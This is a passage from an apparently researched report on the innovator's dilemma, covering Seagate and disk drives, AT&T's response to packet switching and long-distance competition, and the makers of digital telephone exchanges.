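An incumbent has a simpler reason to wait if it fears that a new product will take sales from its old one (cannibalisation). Suppose a new model would earn any maker $10 million a year in profit. A newcomer would gain the full $10 million, but an incumbent that would lose $6 million of yearly profit from its old model would gain only $4 million.

Christensen doubted that fear of losing 5.25-inch drive sales explained Seagate's decision, because the first 3.5-inch drives went into portable computers that had no 5.25-inch drive to replace. He did accept that the fear comes true for a firm that waits until the new product competes in its existing market.

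The economist Mitsuru Igami, whom Christensen encouraged to take a new approach, tried to measure the effect in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (2017). He separates three forces that act on an incumbent. Cannibalisation gives it a reason to delay a new product, while pre-emption gives it a reason to hurry, because launching early can discourage rivals from entering. A difference in development costs could work either way, since an established firm has experience but may also be slow and bureaucratic.

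Igami's data come from annual industry reports that covered nearly every drive maker in the world, and he concentrates on the move from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives between 1981 and 1998. In his 2013 draft, he first uses prices and sales to estimate how readily buyers substituted one size for the other, which indicates how many sales of older drives a new model would cannibalise. He then combines this estimate with a standard model of competition to work out the makers' production costs, and so how much profit each type of firm would earn with any given number of competitors.

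The last step models the timing of firms' decisions. Each year, an established firm can leave the industry, keep making its old drive or introduce the new one, and potential entrants decide whether to come in. Every firm looks ahead and considers what the others are likely to do. Igami estimates the development costs that make the firms' actual decisions most probable. He then simulates the industry's history three times, each time with firms that ignore a different one of the three forces, to see how much the gap between incumbents and entrants changes.

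In the published version, cannibalisation explains at least 57 percent of the gap, up from 51 percent in the draft. Incumbents also had strong reasons to pre-empt their rivals, and they could develop the new drive at a substantially lower cost than entrants. These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that large, established companies are simply bad at new things. Igami suggests that much of what researchers had called organisational inertia may be caused by cannibalisation.

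If Igami is right, some of the delay may have been good business. An owner who cares about total profit should not want a firm to destroy its own sales a year earlier than necessary, even if waiting loses market share. But Igami's model assumes that managers correctly anticipated how the market would develop, which Christensen questioned. Christensen's account probably fits 1985, when Seagate misjudged a market it did not serve, and Igami's fits 1988, when the smaller drives were competing directly with Seagate's main product.

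### Did Seagate fail?

The historian Jill Lepore attacked Christensen's evidence in *The New Yorker* in June 2014. She reexamined his main cases, including disk drives, mechanical excavators, steel and department stores, and argued that the facts were less tidy than his account. Slate (2014) called this the strongest part of her article. Her best-known example is Seagate, a supposed victim of disruption that was still one of the industry's leading firms.

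Seagate's record supports both of them to some extent. Its revenue had stopped growing by 1988, as 3.5-inch drives cut into its desktop sales. In 1989 it bought Control Data's disk drive business, which was strong in advanced components, and used it to build a position in drives for engineering workstations. By 1993, Conner and Quantum, the leaders in 3.5-inch drives, had pushed Seagate to a weak third place in personal computers. Christensen reported this in a note to his 1993 article and agreed with most industry observers that the purchase had saved the company.

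So Seagate lost the lead in its original market within about five years and stayed in business by buying its way into another. This counts as displacement if measured by the company's rank in personal computer drives, but not if measured by its survival. *Seagate Technology 2004* (Barnett and Wang, 2004) reports that Seagate was later losing money and market share before a new chief executive, who took over in 1998, turned it round. By 2003 it had about 30 percent of the market, more than any competitor.

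Lepore also objected to how people had used the theory, especially in fields such as journalism and higher education that have duties besides making a profit. Christensen answered in a Bloomberg Businessweek interview that it was hardly his fault if people overused or misunderstood the word "disruption" (Kennedy, 2020, *When Clayton Christensen and Jill Lepore tangled over 'disruption theory'*). He also complained that Lepore cited only his 1997 book, although he had developed the theory a long way since then. Telecare Aware's *Soapbox Round 2* (2014) agreed with him on this point. His co-author Michael Raynor made a similar argument in Deloitte's *Of waves and ripples*, calling the theory a work in progress.

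That is a fair reply to a critic of one book, but it is less useful to someone who wants to apply the theory. If later versions can explain any apparent exception, no case counts against it. Slate's Will Oremus, quoted in EdSurge (2014), thought that both sides had picked examples that suited them and that neither set settled the question.

### Seventy-seven of Christensen's own cases

Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh avoided that problem by using examples Christensen had chosen. In *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (2015), they took 77 cases from *The Innovator's Dilemma* and its successor, *The Innovator's Solution*, and checked whether each case had four features that the theory requires. They consulted 79 experts, at least one for each case, granted them anonymity, and did not mention disruptive innovation until the end of each interview.

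| Element of the theory | Cases that fit | Share of 77 |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbents were steadily improving their products | 53 | 69% |
| Those improvements went beyond what customers needed | 17 | 22% |
| Incumbents were able to respond | 47 | 61% |
| Incumbents floundered as a result | 48 | 62% |
| All four | 7 | 9% |

The second element, which Christensen calls overshoot, is missing most often. Computer animation replaced drawing by hand because drawing was expensive, and nobody thought hand-drawn films had become too good. One medical expert asked what overshoot would mean in surgery: "too little risk of death?" In other cases the incumbents had no realistic response. Christensen and Raynor suggested that post offices should have offered email, but postal executives had little control over prices or working practices and would have needed skills their organisations lacked. The cases that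 fit all four elements include Amazon, Salesforce and the accounting program QuickBooks.

If the four elements occurred independently, the shares in the table would produce four or five complete cases by chance, but the experts found seven. The comparison is rough because the numbers are so small, but it gives little evidence that the elements are parts of one process.

In *Debating Disruptive Innovation* (Vázquez Sampere, Bienenstock and Zuckerman), Juan Pablo Vázquez Sampere objected that the theory has more than four elements and that 79 people are too few to judge 77 industries. The first objection works against him, because adding requirements could only reduce the number of cases that meet all of them. The second has some force, because most verdicts rest on one person's opinion, though King and Baatartogtokh reply that a handful of mistakes would not change the result.

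The table's 62 percent is probably far too high an estimate of how often incumbents in an ordinary market flounder when a cheap, inferior rival appears, because Christensen and Raynor picked cases where they believed disruption had happened. Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis used a fairer sample in *Demystifying Disruption* (2011), following 36 technologies in seven markets, including technologies that failed. Incumbents introduced initially inferior technologies about as often as entrants did, and entrants using such technologies caused only a small fraction of the disruptions. They also found that an older technology sometimes regained the lead after a newer one had overtaken it.

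### What the theory predicts in advance

Most products that start out worse than the leading one stay worse. The economist Joshua Gans considers this the main difficulty in following Christensen's advice, because an incumbent sees many inferior technologies and cannot tell which will improve enough to matter.

Even a very good forecaster can issue more false warnings than correct ones. Suppose that 100 inferior technologies appear and 10 eventually overtake the leader. If the forecaster spots 8 of those 10 but also mistakenly picks 18 of the other 90, more than two-thirds of the 26 warnings are wrong. A company that responded to every warning would waste most of the money. Gans therefore sees a case for waiting until the threat is clear and then spending heavily to catch up, or buying the newcomer. Seagate made a late response of this kind when it bought Control Data's drive business, although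 Control Data was an older rival.

Christensen's own forecasts had the same problem. An even smaller drive, with 1.8-inch disks, appeared in 1992. Its largest early market was portable heart monitors, and by 1995 newcomers had 98 percent of the drive's $130 million in sales. Christensen and his colleague Joseph Bower thought the old pattern was returning and suggested that firms staying with the 2.5-inch drive would lose their positions. Gary Marks, a marketing executive at Conner, disagreed in public, and they told him he was making the mistake they were warning about. Marks was right, although the 1.8-inch drive later sold well for a few years because Apple used it in the iPod. By 2015 nobody made it, and the 2.5-inch and 3.5-inch sizes dominated the industry. A 2003 prediction that ultrasound would displace X-ray imaging also failed, because X-ray techniques improved quickly and MRI arrived.

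In both forecasts, the new product showed the early signs of disruption because mainstream customers did not want it and the leaders neglected its small market. A forecaster cannot infer the two growth rates in the equation above from those signs, and small differences in the rates determine whether the product catches up in seven years, in 35 or never. The forecaster can measure both rates before the outcome is known, but must then assume that they will continue.

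Christensen's work more firmly supports a narrower prediction. If an incumbent's present customers want a new technology, the incumbent will usually adopt it early and hold its position, as drive makers did with thin-film heads and the 2.5-inch drive. If the first buyers are people it does not serve, it will probably adopt the technology late. In disk drives, the delay was about two years. Igami's data, which cover all the changes in drive size, show that only about half of the incumbents ever switched, and those that did had a similar delay. This pattern is much more useful for predicting who is likely to move first than who will eventually win, since most of the newcomers in disk drives failed too.

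### From a dozen makers to three

Christensen's database ends in 1994, shortly before the industry began to stabilize. There were between 50 and 75 drive makers in the mid-1980s, according to eWeek's *Seagate Revisits Its History*. By the late 1990s about a dozen significant companies were left, and today there are three: Seagate, Western Digital and Toshiba.

The surviving drive makers mostly bought one another, and newcomers with smaller drives played little part this time. IBM sold its drive business to Hitachi at the end of 2002, and Western Digital bought Hitachi's in 2012. Toshiba took over Fujitsu's in 2009. Flash memory, which stores data on chips and has no moving parts, replaced disk drives in most laptops, and it came largely from chip makers.

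Seagate, which had cancelled its 3.5-inch drive in 1985, later acquired the drive businesses of Conner and Quantum, the two firms that had beaten it with drives of that size. It bought Conner in 1996. Maxtor bought Quantum's disk drive business in 2001, and Seagate bought Maxtor in 2006.

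## Telephone companies and packet switching

In the early 1960s, when AT&T ran nearly all long-distance telephone service in the United States, the engineer Paul Baran proposed sending messages as small blocks of data. AT&T's senior engineers told him the idea would not work. Forty years later, AT&T had lost most of its long-distance market, and one of its former subsidiaries bought it. Most of the lost business went to rivals that carried ordinary telephone calls, not to companies using Baran's idea, and those rivals needed regulators' help to compete.

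### How computers share a line

Circuit switching reserves a line, or a channel on a line, between two parties for the whole call, even when nobody is speaking. This suits conversation fairly well, because one person or the other is usually talking. But someone at a computer terminal types a command, waits, reads and thinks, so the circuit is idle for most of the session.

Packet switching cuts data into blocks, labels each with its destination and sends them over lines that also carry other people's blocks. In Baran's design, each switching computer kept a copy of a block until the next computer confirmed receiving it. If no confirmation came, the first computer sent another copy by a different route. Blocks could arrive out of order, so the receiving end sorted them.

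Suppose 100 terminals each need 10 kilobits per second (kbit/s) while sending, and each sends 5 percent of the time. Separate circuits must reserve 1,000 kbit/s. On average only five terminals send at once, so the average traffic is 50 kbit/s. A shared line of exactly that size would be too small more than a third of the time. If the terminals send independently, the number sending has a standard deviation of

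√(100 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 2.2.

Four standard deviations above the average is about 14 terminals, or 140 kbit/s. More than 14 terminals send at once only about 0.014 percent of the time, and some packets then wait briefly. The shared line needs about a seventh of the capacity that circuits do.

Packet switching saves much less capacity for voice. If each of the 100 users sent 40 percent of the time, as a person on the telephone might, the same calculation gives a shared line of nearly 600 kbit/s. That is still a saving, but AT&T already had a working circuit network, which carried mostly voice.

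Packet switching also requires fewer lines. *Packet Switching*, a history of Britain's first public packet network, gives the example of six computers, which need 15 private lines if each connects directly to every other, but only six if they all connect to one switch.

### What AT&T's engineers objected to

In 1959 Baran joined RAND, a research institute that then worked almost entirely for the US Air Force. He wanted a military network that could survive a nuclear attack, so that neither superpower would feel it had to fire first. The telephone system depended on a hierarchy of switching centres, and an attack on American missile bases could have disabled it by accident. Baran's simulations showed that a network with about three times the minimum number of links would keep working after an enemy destroyed half or more of its switching points.

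A message crossing this net might pass through many switches, and telephone engineers had good reason to doubt that it would arrive intact. Baran recalled in O'Neill (1990), *An Interview with Paul Baran*, that AT&T never sent a long-distance call through more than five switches. Every analogue link added noise and distortion, so callers on a longer chain would have struggled to hear each other. Digital signals avoid this problem because each switch can read the ones and zeros and send out a clean copy. In 1960, however, AT&T was still developing digital transmission, which its engineers had designed only for short distances.

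AT&T also had to keep a national telephone system running while changing it. Anything new had to work with all the old equipment, so the company planned to introduce digital technology by replacing analogue parts one at a time. Baran's network needed a different architecture from the start. He conceded that the existing architecture was providing the best telephone service in the world.

AT&T also had a commercial objection. Leonard Kleinrock, who helped develop the theory of packet networks, writes in *History of Tier 1 Networks* (2026) that he once thought the company foolish. He still considers its refusal a long-term mistake, but now thinks it made sense in the short term because few customers wanted data communications and a network would have cost perhaps $1 billion.

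Some of AT&T's other reasons were worse. The company denied that its network was vulnerable and refused to give RAND its maps. As Baran remembered it, one AT&T manager, Jack Osterman, was open about the fear of cannibalisation, saying that the idea could not work and that, even if it could, AT&T would never let anyone create "a competitor to ourselves". In a 2001 interview with Wired, Baran said that the Air Force had offered to pay for the network, so cost should not have been decisive for his proposal.

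AT&T was also divided. Digital engineers at Bell Labs, its research arm, understood and liked Baran's proposal, but headquarters considered those engineers impractical. Ed David of Bell Labs held a meeting at his house to help Baran and AT&T's chief engineer understand each other. He translated Baran's ideas into the part numbers of Western Electric, AT&T's equipment manufacturer.

After AT&T refused to take part, RAND recommended in 1965 that the Air Force build the network without it, and a review committee agreed. The Department of Defense then ruled that the job belonged to its new Defense Communications Agency. History of Computer Communications' *Paul Baran* describes the agency's staff as having no digital experience and being the kind of people who had been most sceptical of the idea. Baran feared that they would build the network badly and discredit the idea for years. In 1966 he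 and Frank Eldridge, a friend who worked on communications funding at the Pentagon, agreed that the agency should not get the money to build the network.

So the inventor himself made the final decision to stop the network. Most of this account depends on what he remembered decades later, and he had reason to remember his opponents as slow, so his admission that they had sound technical grounds is more believable.

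### Davies, the Post Office and ARPANET

Donald Davies, a computer scientist at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, independently had the same idea in 1965. He was working on computers that many people could use at once from separate terminals, and found that existing telephone connections were poorly suited to them. Davies coined the term "packet switching" and asked the British Post Office, which ran the country's telephones, to build a trial network. The laboratory had money only for a small network on its own site, which was working by 1970.

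Senior Post Office managers were polite but lukewarm about packet switching. Data was a tiny business next to voice, and the telephone exchanges already needed expensive modernisation. The Post Office was also changing from a government department into a public corporation. Like most telephone operators, it preferred a separate circuit-switched data network. In 1974 it asked for bids to build one, but they were too expensive, which strengthened the case for packet switching.

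As a hedge, the Post Office had already ordered 13 computers from Ferranti in August 1973, for £750,000, to run an experimental packet service in London, Manchester and Glasgow. The trial formally began in April 1977, more than eleven years after Davies's proposal. In the first version, the switching units averaged one fault every 90 minutes. Even so, the work gave Post Office engineers considerable influence over X.25, the international standard for public packet networks, which telephone operators agreed on in 1976.

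The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, was paying for computers at several universities and wanted researchers to be able to reach any of them from one terminal. Baran had designed his own network to survive a nuclear war, but he said it was a myth that ARPA had built its network, ARPANET, for that purpose. ARPANET linked four sites in December 1969.

At first this was good business for AT&T. Miles Fidelman, writing in the same 2026 discussion as Kleinrock, recalls that AT&T's long-distance division supplied most of the lines. AT&T collected rent on them and lost few calls, because ARPANET's users could not yet replace their telephones with it. John Day, another participant, thinks the United States was lucky that AT&T did not take an interest sooner. He says Europe's national telephone monopolies moved early to protect themselves and obstructed independent networks.

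### Bell Labs' networks and Net 1000

AT&T's own researchers worked on packet switching. According to *History of Tier 1 Networks* (Martin, 2026), Sandy Fraser's work at Bell Labs produced an experimental network called Spider in the early 1970s. It led to Datakit, which AT&T sold in the early 1980s and which some customers used until the early 2010s. AT&T had more trouble turning this knowledge into a large public service.

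Kleinrock recalls three attempts by AT&T to enter packet switching. The company discussed a Bell Packet Switching Service in the mid- to late 1970s but let the idea fade away. It then announced an Advanced Communication Service for 1979 but never put it into operation. In 1983 it launched Net 1000, which offered large companies storage and computing as well as data transmission. Most of these companies already had their own computers and did not want to use AT&T's.

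According to Kleinrock, AT&T closed Net 1000 in 1984 at a loss of around $1 billion. The closure probably came in 1986, since INPUT (1986), a market research report, lists the cancellation among that year's events, and another INPUT report from 1986 has a section on it. The loss figure relies on Kleinrock's memory and is best treated as a rough estimate.

Telenet, the leading public packet network in 1986, also belonged to telephone companies. GTE and United Telecom owned it jointly through US Sprint and had just merged it with a rival, Uninet, which strengthened its lead. AT&T sold a simpler packet service, which had 99 service points that year, according to *AT&T's ACCUNET(R) Packet Service* (1986). When AT&T withdrew its X.25 service from federal customers, a spokeswoman described the company as "never a dominant player" in that market, according to Nextgov's *AT&T disconnects vintage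 net service* (1998).

AT&T did much better with frame relay, a later packet service that linked companies' offices. In 1998 it had more than half of the market, according to an unnamed source close to the company quoted in the *Los Angeles Times* article "AT&T Restores Service to Data Network Users". It had evidently kept its relationships with corporate customers through two decades of failed and second-rate data services.

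### How regulators opened the network

For much of the twentieth century, AT&T barred customers from attaching equipment it had not supplied. Its local companies sued the maker of a plastic cover for telephone mouthpieces. Tom Carter, a Texas radio dealer, sold a cradle that connected a telephone handset to a two-way radio. In June 1968 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled in his favour and held that AT&T's ban had been unlawful from the start. *The Unraveling, Part 2*, a history of AT&T's loss of its monopoly, notes that other manufacturers could then sell modems, which connect computers to telephone lines.

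MCI started by planning a microwave radio link between Chicago and St Louis for small businesses along the route. Regulators had encouraged AT&T to charge the same rates on busy and quiet routes, so customers on busy routes paid more than their service cost and helped to pay for the quiet ones. MCI could therefore undercut AT&T on a busy route without better technology. AT&T justifiably complained that this was "cream-skimming".

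The FCC nevertheless approved MCI's plan by four votes to three. In 1971 it let other companies sell private lines, which connect fixed points for a single customer. In 1974 it ordered AT&T to connect MCI's lines to local telephone exchanges. The following year MCI used those connections to launch Execunet, which let its customers dial anyone in another city. This was ordinary long-distance service, which went beyond the competition the FCC had intended. The FCC tried to stop Execunet, but the courts sided with MCI.

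Large organisations could already avoid AT&T's long-distance rates by leasing lines between their offices and sending internal calls over them, as *Advances in Network Technology* explains. The federal government ran the largest of these private networks. But AT&T did not lease companies its better technology, digital lines, until 1982, twenty years after it began using such lines itself, according to History of Computer Communications' *AT&T and the T-1 Tariffs 1982-1984*.

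The largest change came at the beginning of 1984, when AT&T gave up its local telephone companies to settle a government antitrust case. These companies became the regional Bells. The settlement kept the Bells out of most long-distance service and required them to give AT&T's competitors equal connections to their customers. *Some Costs of Competition* says the settlement played a key part in creating a separate long-distance market. The settlement left AT&T with most of that market and excluded the companies that might have been its strongest competitors.

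Computing did influence the regulators. In the mid-1960s the FCC began an inquiry into services combining computers with communications lines. The inquiry convinced many of the staff that no single company could anticipate everything computer users would need. The economist Manley Irwin used this argument to persuade Bernard Strassburg, the FCC official in charge of telephone regulation, to support MCI. Computing therefore contributed to AT&T's loss of its monopoly before many people used computer networks. But most of the traffic MCI later won was telephone calls.

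### AT&T's share of long distance

FCC (2003) gives AT&T's share of all the revenue that long-distance carriers reported, excluding local telephone companies.

| Year | AT&T's share | AT&T's long-distance revenue | Average price per minute, interstate and international |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 90.1% | $34.9 billion | 32 cents |
| 1988 | 74.6% | $35.4 billion | 23 cents |
| 1992 | 60.8% | $35.5 billion | 19 cents |
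| 1995 | 51.8% | $38.4 billion | 17 cents |
| 1998 | 43.1% | $40.7 billion | 14 cents |
| 2001 | 37.4% | $33.9 billion | 10 cents |

Competition among telephone companies explains AT&T's loss of long-distance market share far better than packet switching does. AT&T lost about 4.9 percent of its remaining share each year from 1984 to 1995, and about 5.3 percent a year from 1995 to 2001. The decline hardly accelerated in the second period, when the general public took up the internet. The internet could have hurt every carrier equally without changing AT&T's share, but the industry's total long-distance revenue kept rising until 2000.

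AT&T's revenue gave almost no warning that competitors were taking its market share. Revenue was higher in 1998 than in 1984, although the company's share had fallen by more than half, because Americans made many more calls as prices fell. *Long Distance Market Shares* (Zolnierek, Rangos and Eisner, 1999) found that AT&T's calling minutes had doubled since 1984, while other carriers' minutes had grown more than tenfold.

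The customers who left AT&T were probably the ones who called most, since people who made few calls had less to gain by switching. At the end of 1996, about 63 percent of American telephone lines still had AT&T as their long-distance carrier, but AT&T collected only 48 percent of long-distance carriers' revenue that year.

New technology did hurt AT&T in another way. MCI and Sprint had newer and more efficient networks, and in 1988 AT&T took a $6.7 billion charge for equipment that digital machines were replacing. The Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Will Take $6.7-Billion Charge for 1st Annual Loss* reported that this would produce the first annual loss in the company's history. In 1986, AT&T was also losing money on computers while still dominating long distance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Planning Big Write-Off, 27,400 Job Cut*.

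The Telecommunications Act of 1996 allowed the regional Bells to offer long-distance service once they had opened their local markets to competitors. They served almost no long-distance households in 1999 but 15.8 percent by 2002. AT&T was still the largest carrier in 2001, well ahead of MCI, which had a 23.4 percent share, so a measure based on rank would show no displacement.

By then the whole long-distance market was shrinking. According to the FCC, long-distance revenue, including that of local companies, fell from about $110 billion in 2000 to $71 billion in 2004 and $69 billion in 2005. The California Public Utilities Commission (2005) quoted the state attorney general's view that long distance was in "rapid and irreversible decline".

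The FCC's *SBC Communications Inc. and AT&T Corp. Applications for Approval of Transfer* (2005) approved SBC's purchase of AT&T on 31 October 2005. SBC paid around $16 billion. Next TV's *FCC Approves Verizon-MCI and SBC-AT&T* reported that the commission also approved Verizon's purchase of MCI for about $8 billion. Verizon and SBC had both grown out of the regional Bells, so local telephone companies now owned the country's two largest long-distance carriers.

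### Mobile phones, internet calls and apps

The local companies were losing telephone customers too. The United States had 175.1 million fixed telephone lines in December 2005 and 167.5 million a year later. Telecompetitor's *CLECs Losing Local Loop Market Share* attributes the decline mainly to people switching to mobile phones. By December 2007 there were 158.4 million fixed lines and 249.2 million mobile subscribers, according to Converge Digest.

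Mobile plans sold a monthly allowance of minutes for calls anywhere in the country, so customers had less reason to pay separately for long distance. Customers' spending on long-distance calls peaked at $93.3 billion in 1999 and had fallen to a preliminary $39.6 billion by 2008, according to the FCC. Their spending on mobile service rose from $30.2 billion in 1997 to $120.5 billion in 2008. Nearly all those mobile calls still used circuit switching. Much of the mobile revenue went to the former Bells, which owned the old local networks and all or part of the largest mobile companies.

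Packet switching reached the home telephone through internet calling, which converts speech into packets and sends them over a broadband connection. AT&T sold an early version called CallVantage, which offered unlimited domestic calls for $20 to $30 a month. The Los Angeles Times' *AT&T hangs up on Internet telephone service* (2009) explains that CallVantage let AT&T compete in other local companies' territories without owning a line there.

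AT&T closed CallVantage in November 2009, and Verizon announced that year that it was ending a similar service. ABC7 New York reported that mobile phones and the cable companies' telephone services had overshadowed both. Many of the cable services also used packets, but the cable companies owned the lines into their customers' homes and could sell calls, television and internet access together.

Local telephone companies' lines became more valuable than the calls they carried. When the FCC approved the 2005 mergers, it required SBC and Verizon, for two years, to sell DSL (broadband over telephone wires) to people who did not want telephone service. This requirement made sense only because customers could already imagine paying a telephone company for a connection and getting their calls elsewhere.

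Large numbers of customers soon began calling and messaging over the internet. Skype offered free calls between computers from 2003. WhatsApp introduced messaging in 2009 and voice calls in 2015. A telephone company that carries a WhatsApp call earns money from the data connection but not from the call. Skype did not keep its customers either. Microsoft bought it for $8.5 billion in 2011 and closed it in 2025.

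### From invention to lost revenue

American long-distance revenue peaked in 2000, 38 years after Baran published the main elements of his network in 1962 and 31 years after ARPANET began. The decline started before most people could make a call over the internet, and Skype launched three years after the peak. By 2004, when AT&T launched its internet calling service, CallVantage, long-distance revenue had already fallen by 35 percent. E-mail may have replaced some calls before then, but price cuts and mobile phones were the larger causes.

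AT&T lost market share on a different timetable. Customers could first buy ordinary long-distance service from MCI in 1975, yet AT&T still had 90 percent of long-distance carriers' revenue nine years later. MCI's customers had to dial extra digits in those years, and many people had no alternative carrier. Switching became easy once local telephone companies had to treat all carriers equally, and AT&T lost another 38 percentage points in eleven years. Its rivals had already been selling much the same service for almost a decade.

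### Closing the old network

Telephone companies are now retiring both their circuit switches and the copper wires that connected those switches to customers. Either can go first. Many companies, for example, have sent packet-based calls over copper for years.

Britain set a national date for closing its old telephone network. BT had planned to finish in December 2025, but in 2024 it postponed the deadline to the end of January 2027. Many older and disabled people had emergency alarms that relied on the old lines. Most customers who switch to the new service keep their number and plug their telephone into a broadband router.

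The United States has no single date for retiring its traditional telephone network. By the end of 2022 it had fewer than 30 million traditional switched lines and more than twice as many internet-based ones. AT&T announced in 2024 that it hoped to retire most of its copper network by the end of 2029. It said in a 2025 notice that it would stop providing one of its home telephone services wherever copper was the only connection. That service already turned calls into packets, so in these places AT&T was abandoning the copper wires themselves. AT&T (2026) describes a year-long process of letters, texts, e-mails and calls to move customers to newer services.

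The remaining customers are often the most expensive to reach. AT&T has asked California to release it from its duty to serve anyone in its territory who wants a telephone line, according to Fierce Network's *Service providers ditch landline voice, unprofitable areas*. Smaller companies have less choice. NT&T, a Nebraska company, used the network of a larger company, Lumen. After Lumen stopped selling it wholesale telephone service, NT&T applied to end voice and data services for about 3,756 customers in five states.

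## Telephone equipment makers and the move to digital exchanges

About a dozen manufacturers made most of the circuit switches that telephone companies are now retiring. In the 1970s and 1980s, these makers replaced mechanical exchanges, the machines that connect callers, with computers, and most of the leading makers kept their customers. In the 1990s and 2000s, routers, which direct packets of data, took over the work of exchanges, and the two largest North American makers collapsed. These were Lucent, formerly AT&T's manufacturing arm Western Electric, and Canada's Nortel, formerly Northern Telecom.

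### Speech as a stream of numbers

A telephone turns sound into a varying voltage. Digital equipment measures that voltage 8,000 times a second and records each measurement as an 8-bit number, which allows 256 levels. A call therefore needs

8,000 × 8 = 64,000 bits per second

in each direction, or 64 kbit/s. Equipment can rebuild a signal only if it has more than two samples for each cycle of the highest frequency. Telephone speech goes up to about 3,400 cycles a second, so 8,000 samples leave some margin. Butcher, Baker and colleagues (1991), in *Global Competitiveness of U.S. Advanced-Technology Manufacturing Industries*, a US trade commission report, wrote that a pair of glass fibres could carry 1.7 billion bits a second, or about 26,000 calls. That works out to roughly 64 kbit/s per call.

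Older exchanges joined two callers by closing metal contacts, but a digital exchange connects them using computer memory. It takes one number from each line every 125 millionths of a second, stores the numbers in order, and reads them out in a different order. To connect line 3 to line 17, it sends out line 3's number when line 17's turn comes. The caller keeps that turn until the call ends, so this is still circuit switching.

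### The cost of the software

Digital exchanges took up less space and used less electricity. *Digital SPC Switching Technology* (Fischman and Jorstad, 1990) also lists savings in maintenance. One central office could maintain many exchanges, because software located faults automatically and technicians could change a customer's number remotely.

For manufacturers, most of the cost of a mechanical exchange was in building each one, whereas most of the cost of a digital exchange was in developing it before the first sale. The Swedish company Ericsson developed the AXE, its digital exchange of the 1970s, in partnership with the Swedish telephone authority. Development cost about 500 million kronor, or roughly $110 million at the time, and Ericsson's *Development of the AXE system* puts the company's own share at about three-quarters. By about 1990, according to Butcher and colleagues, a new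 digital exchange cost between $1 billion and $1.5 billion to develop, and software accounted for about 75 percent of that.

A large maker could spread this cost over many more lines. The leading suppliers installed 32 million digital lines in 1988. If they kept installing lines at that rate for ten years, a development cost of $1.25 billion would come to about $20 a line for a maker with 19 percent of the market and about $130 a line for one with 3 percent.

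### Northern Telecom, Ericsson and ITT

Western Electric's first digital long-distance exchange entered service in Chicago in early 1976, according to Telephone World's *Overview & Background on Electronic & Digital Switching Systems*, so the company was not late with the technology. But AT&T chose an analogue design for its local exchanges, which connect directly to homes and offices, because it thought digital ones were unnecessary and uneconomic there. It also had to recover the cost of equipment designed to last for decades. Regulators liked long service lives because these spread that cost over future customers.

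Northern Telecom announced a full range of digital equipment in February 1976 and brought a digital local exchange to the United States in 1979. AT&T's own local companies bought it because they wanted its more advanced features and because the government's antitrust suit had made them unsure whether they could keep relying on Western Electric. Butcher and colleagues found estimates of Northern Telecom's American market share ranging from 42 to 85 percent. AT&T then recovered, and from 1984 the two companies together had more than 80 percent of American digital exchange sales.

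Northern Telecom was an industry insider that had belonged to the Bell System until 1956 and had a guaranteed customer in its parent, Bell Canada. American Affairs' *Who Lost Lucent?*, an essay in favour of industrial policy, adds that Western Electric, hoping to avoid further antitrust action, helped Northern Telecom develop an advanced digital exchange.

Ericsson began delivering the AXE in 1977 and eventually sold it in 130 countries. Its software consisted of independent modules, which made it easier to change one part without disturbing the rest. Ericsson's *AXE a ticket to the major league* reports that having Northern Telecom as a competitor helped, because customers felt safer choosing digital equipment when two companies sold it.

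ITT, an American conglomerate, had bought Western Electric's foreign factories in 1925 and was the world's other leading equipment maker in the 1970s. It developed a digital exchange called System 12 but could not adapt the software to North American standards, and gave up on the American market in 1986. That year it sold its telecommunications business to a French state-owned company, which used it to form Alcatel. American Affairs attributes the sale to debts from buying unrelated businesses and to pressure from corporate raiders. The software problems and the financial pressure could both have contributed, since a heavily indebted company had little money for more software.

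| Maker | Share of world market, about 1988 | What had happened or soon did |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Telecom | 19% | Became the largest supplier |
| AT&T (Western Electric) | 17% | Recovered after a late start |
| Alcatel | 15% | Bought ITT's business in 1986 |
| Ericsson | 9% | Sold the AXE worldwide |
| NEC | 8% | Remained a main supplier in Japan |
| GEC Plessey | 7% | Formed from two British makers |
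| Siemens | 6% | Bought GTE's business outside North America |
| GTE | 4% | Sold its business to AT&T and Siemens |

The shares come from Fischman and Jorstad. ITT was no longer listed, but its factories, exchange and customers still belonged to one of the three largest makers. Northern Telecom had overtaken Western Electric, which was still second. The smaller makers were the main losers, as one would expect given the rising cost of software.

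### Guaranteed customers

Most national telephone companies bought from domestic suppliers. In the main producing countries, those suppliers provided 85 to 100 percent of the equipment in public networks. American Affairs quotes the president of Japan's telephone company as saying in 1981 that the company would buy nothing from the United States except "mops and buckets".

Each country had its own technical standards, which also kept foreign makers out. Of the European makers, only Siemens had entered the American market by the end of the 1980s.

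Telephone companies also replaced exchanges slowly, which gave a late supplier time to catch up. According to a history published by the University of Melbourne, Australia's telephone company placed small remote AXE units at many sites, which let it quickly offer digital service to major customers without converting the whole network.

Makers of office exchanges, the switchboards that companies own, lacked this protection. Once regulators let businesses choose their own equipment, AT&T's share of this market fell from 100 percent in 1968 to 45 percent in 1980, according to History of Computer Communications' *Networking*. AT&T lost about 6.4 percent of its remaining share each year, faster than it later lost share in long-distance calls. The trade site No Jitter reports that American makers' combined share then fell from 74 to 38 percent during the 1980s.

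In office exchanges, much as in long-distance service, customers' freedom to choose a supplier hurt AT&T more than the move to digital equipment did. New technology cannot explain most of AT&T's early loss, because the first computer-based exchange appeared only in 1976. Until then, competitors sold slightly improved versions of AT&T's design.

### Cisco and the router

Leonard Bosack and Sandy Lerner, a married couple who worked with computers at Stanford University, founded Cisco in December 1984. Universities and companies had linked the computers in each building and now wanted to connect those separate networks. Cisco's routers connected them and worked with nearly every set of communication rules that computer makers used. *The Pursuit of Shareholder Value* (Carpenter and Lazonick, 2023) reports that 75 venture capital firms turned the founders down before one invested $2.5 million.

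Cisco's revenue grew from $70 million in fiscal 1990 to $22.3 billion in fiscal 2001, an average of about 69 percent a year, and its workforce grew from 254 to 38,000. This growth was the first half of an indirect entry, like DEC's start among engineers, and the next step would have been a move into telephone companies' networks.

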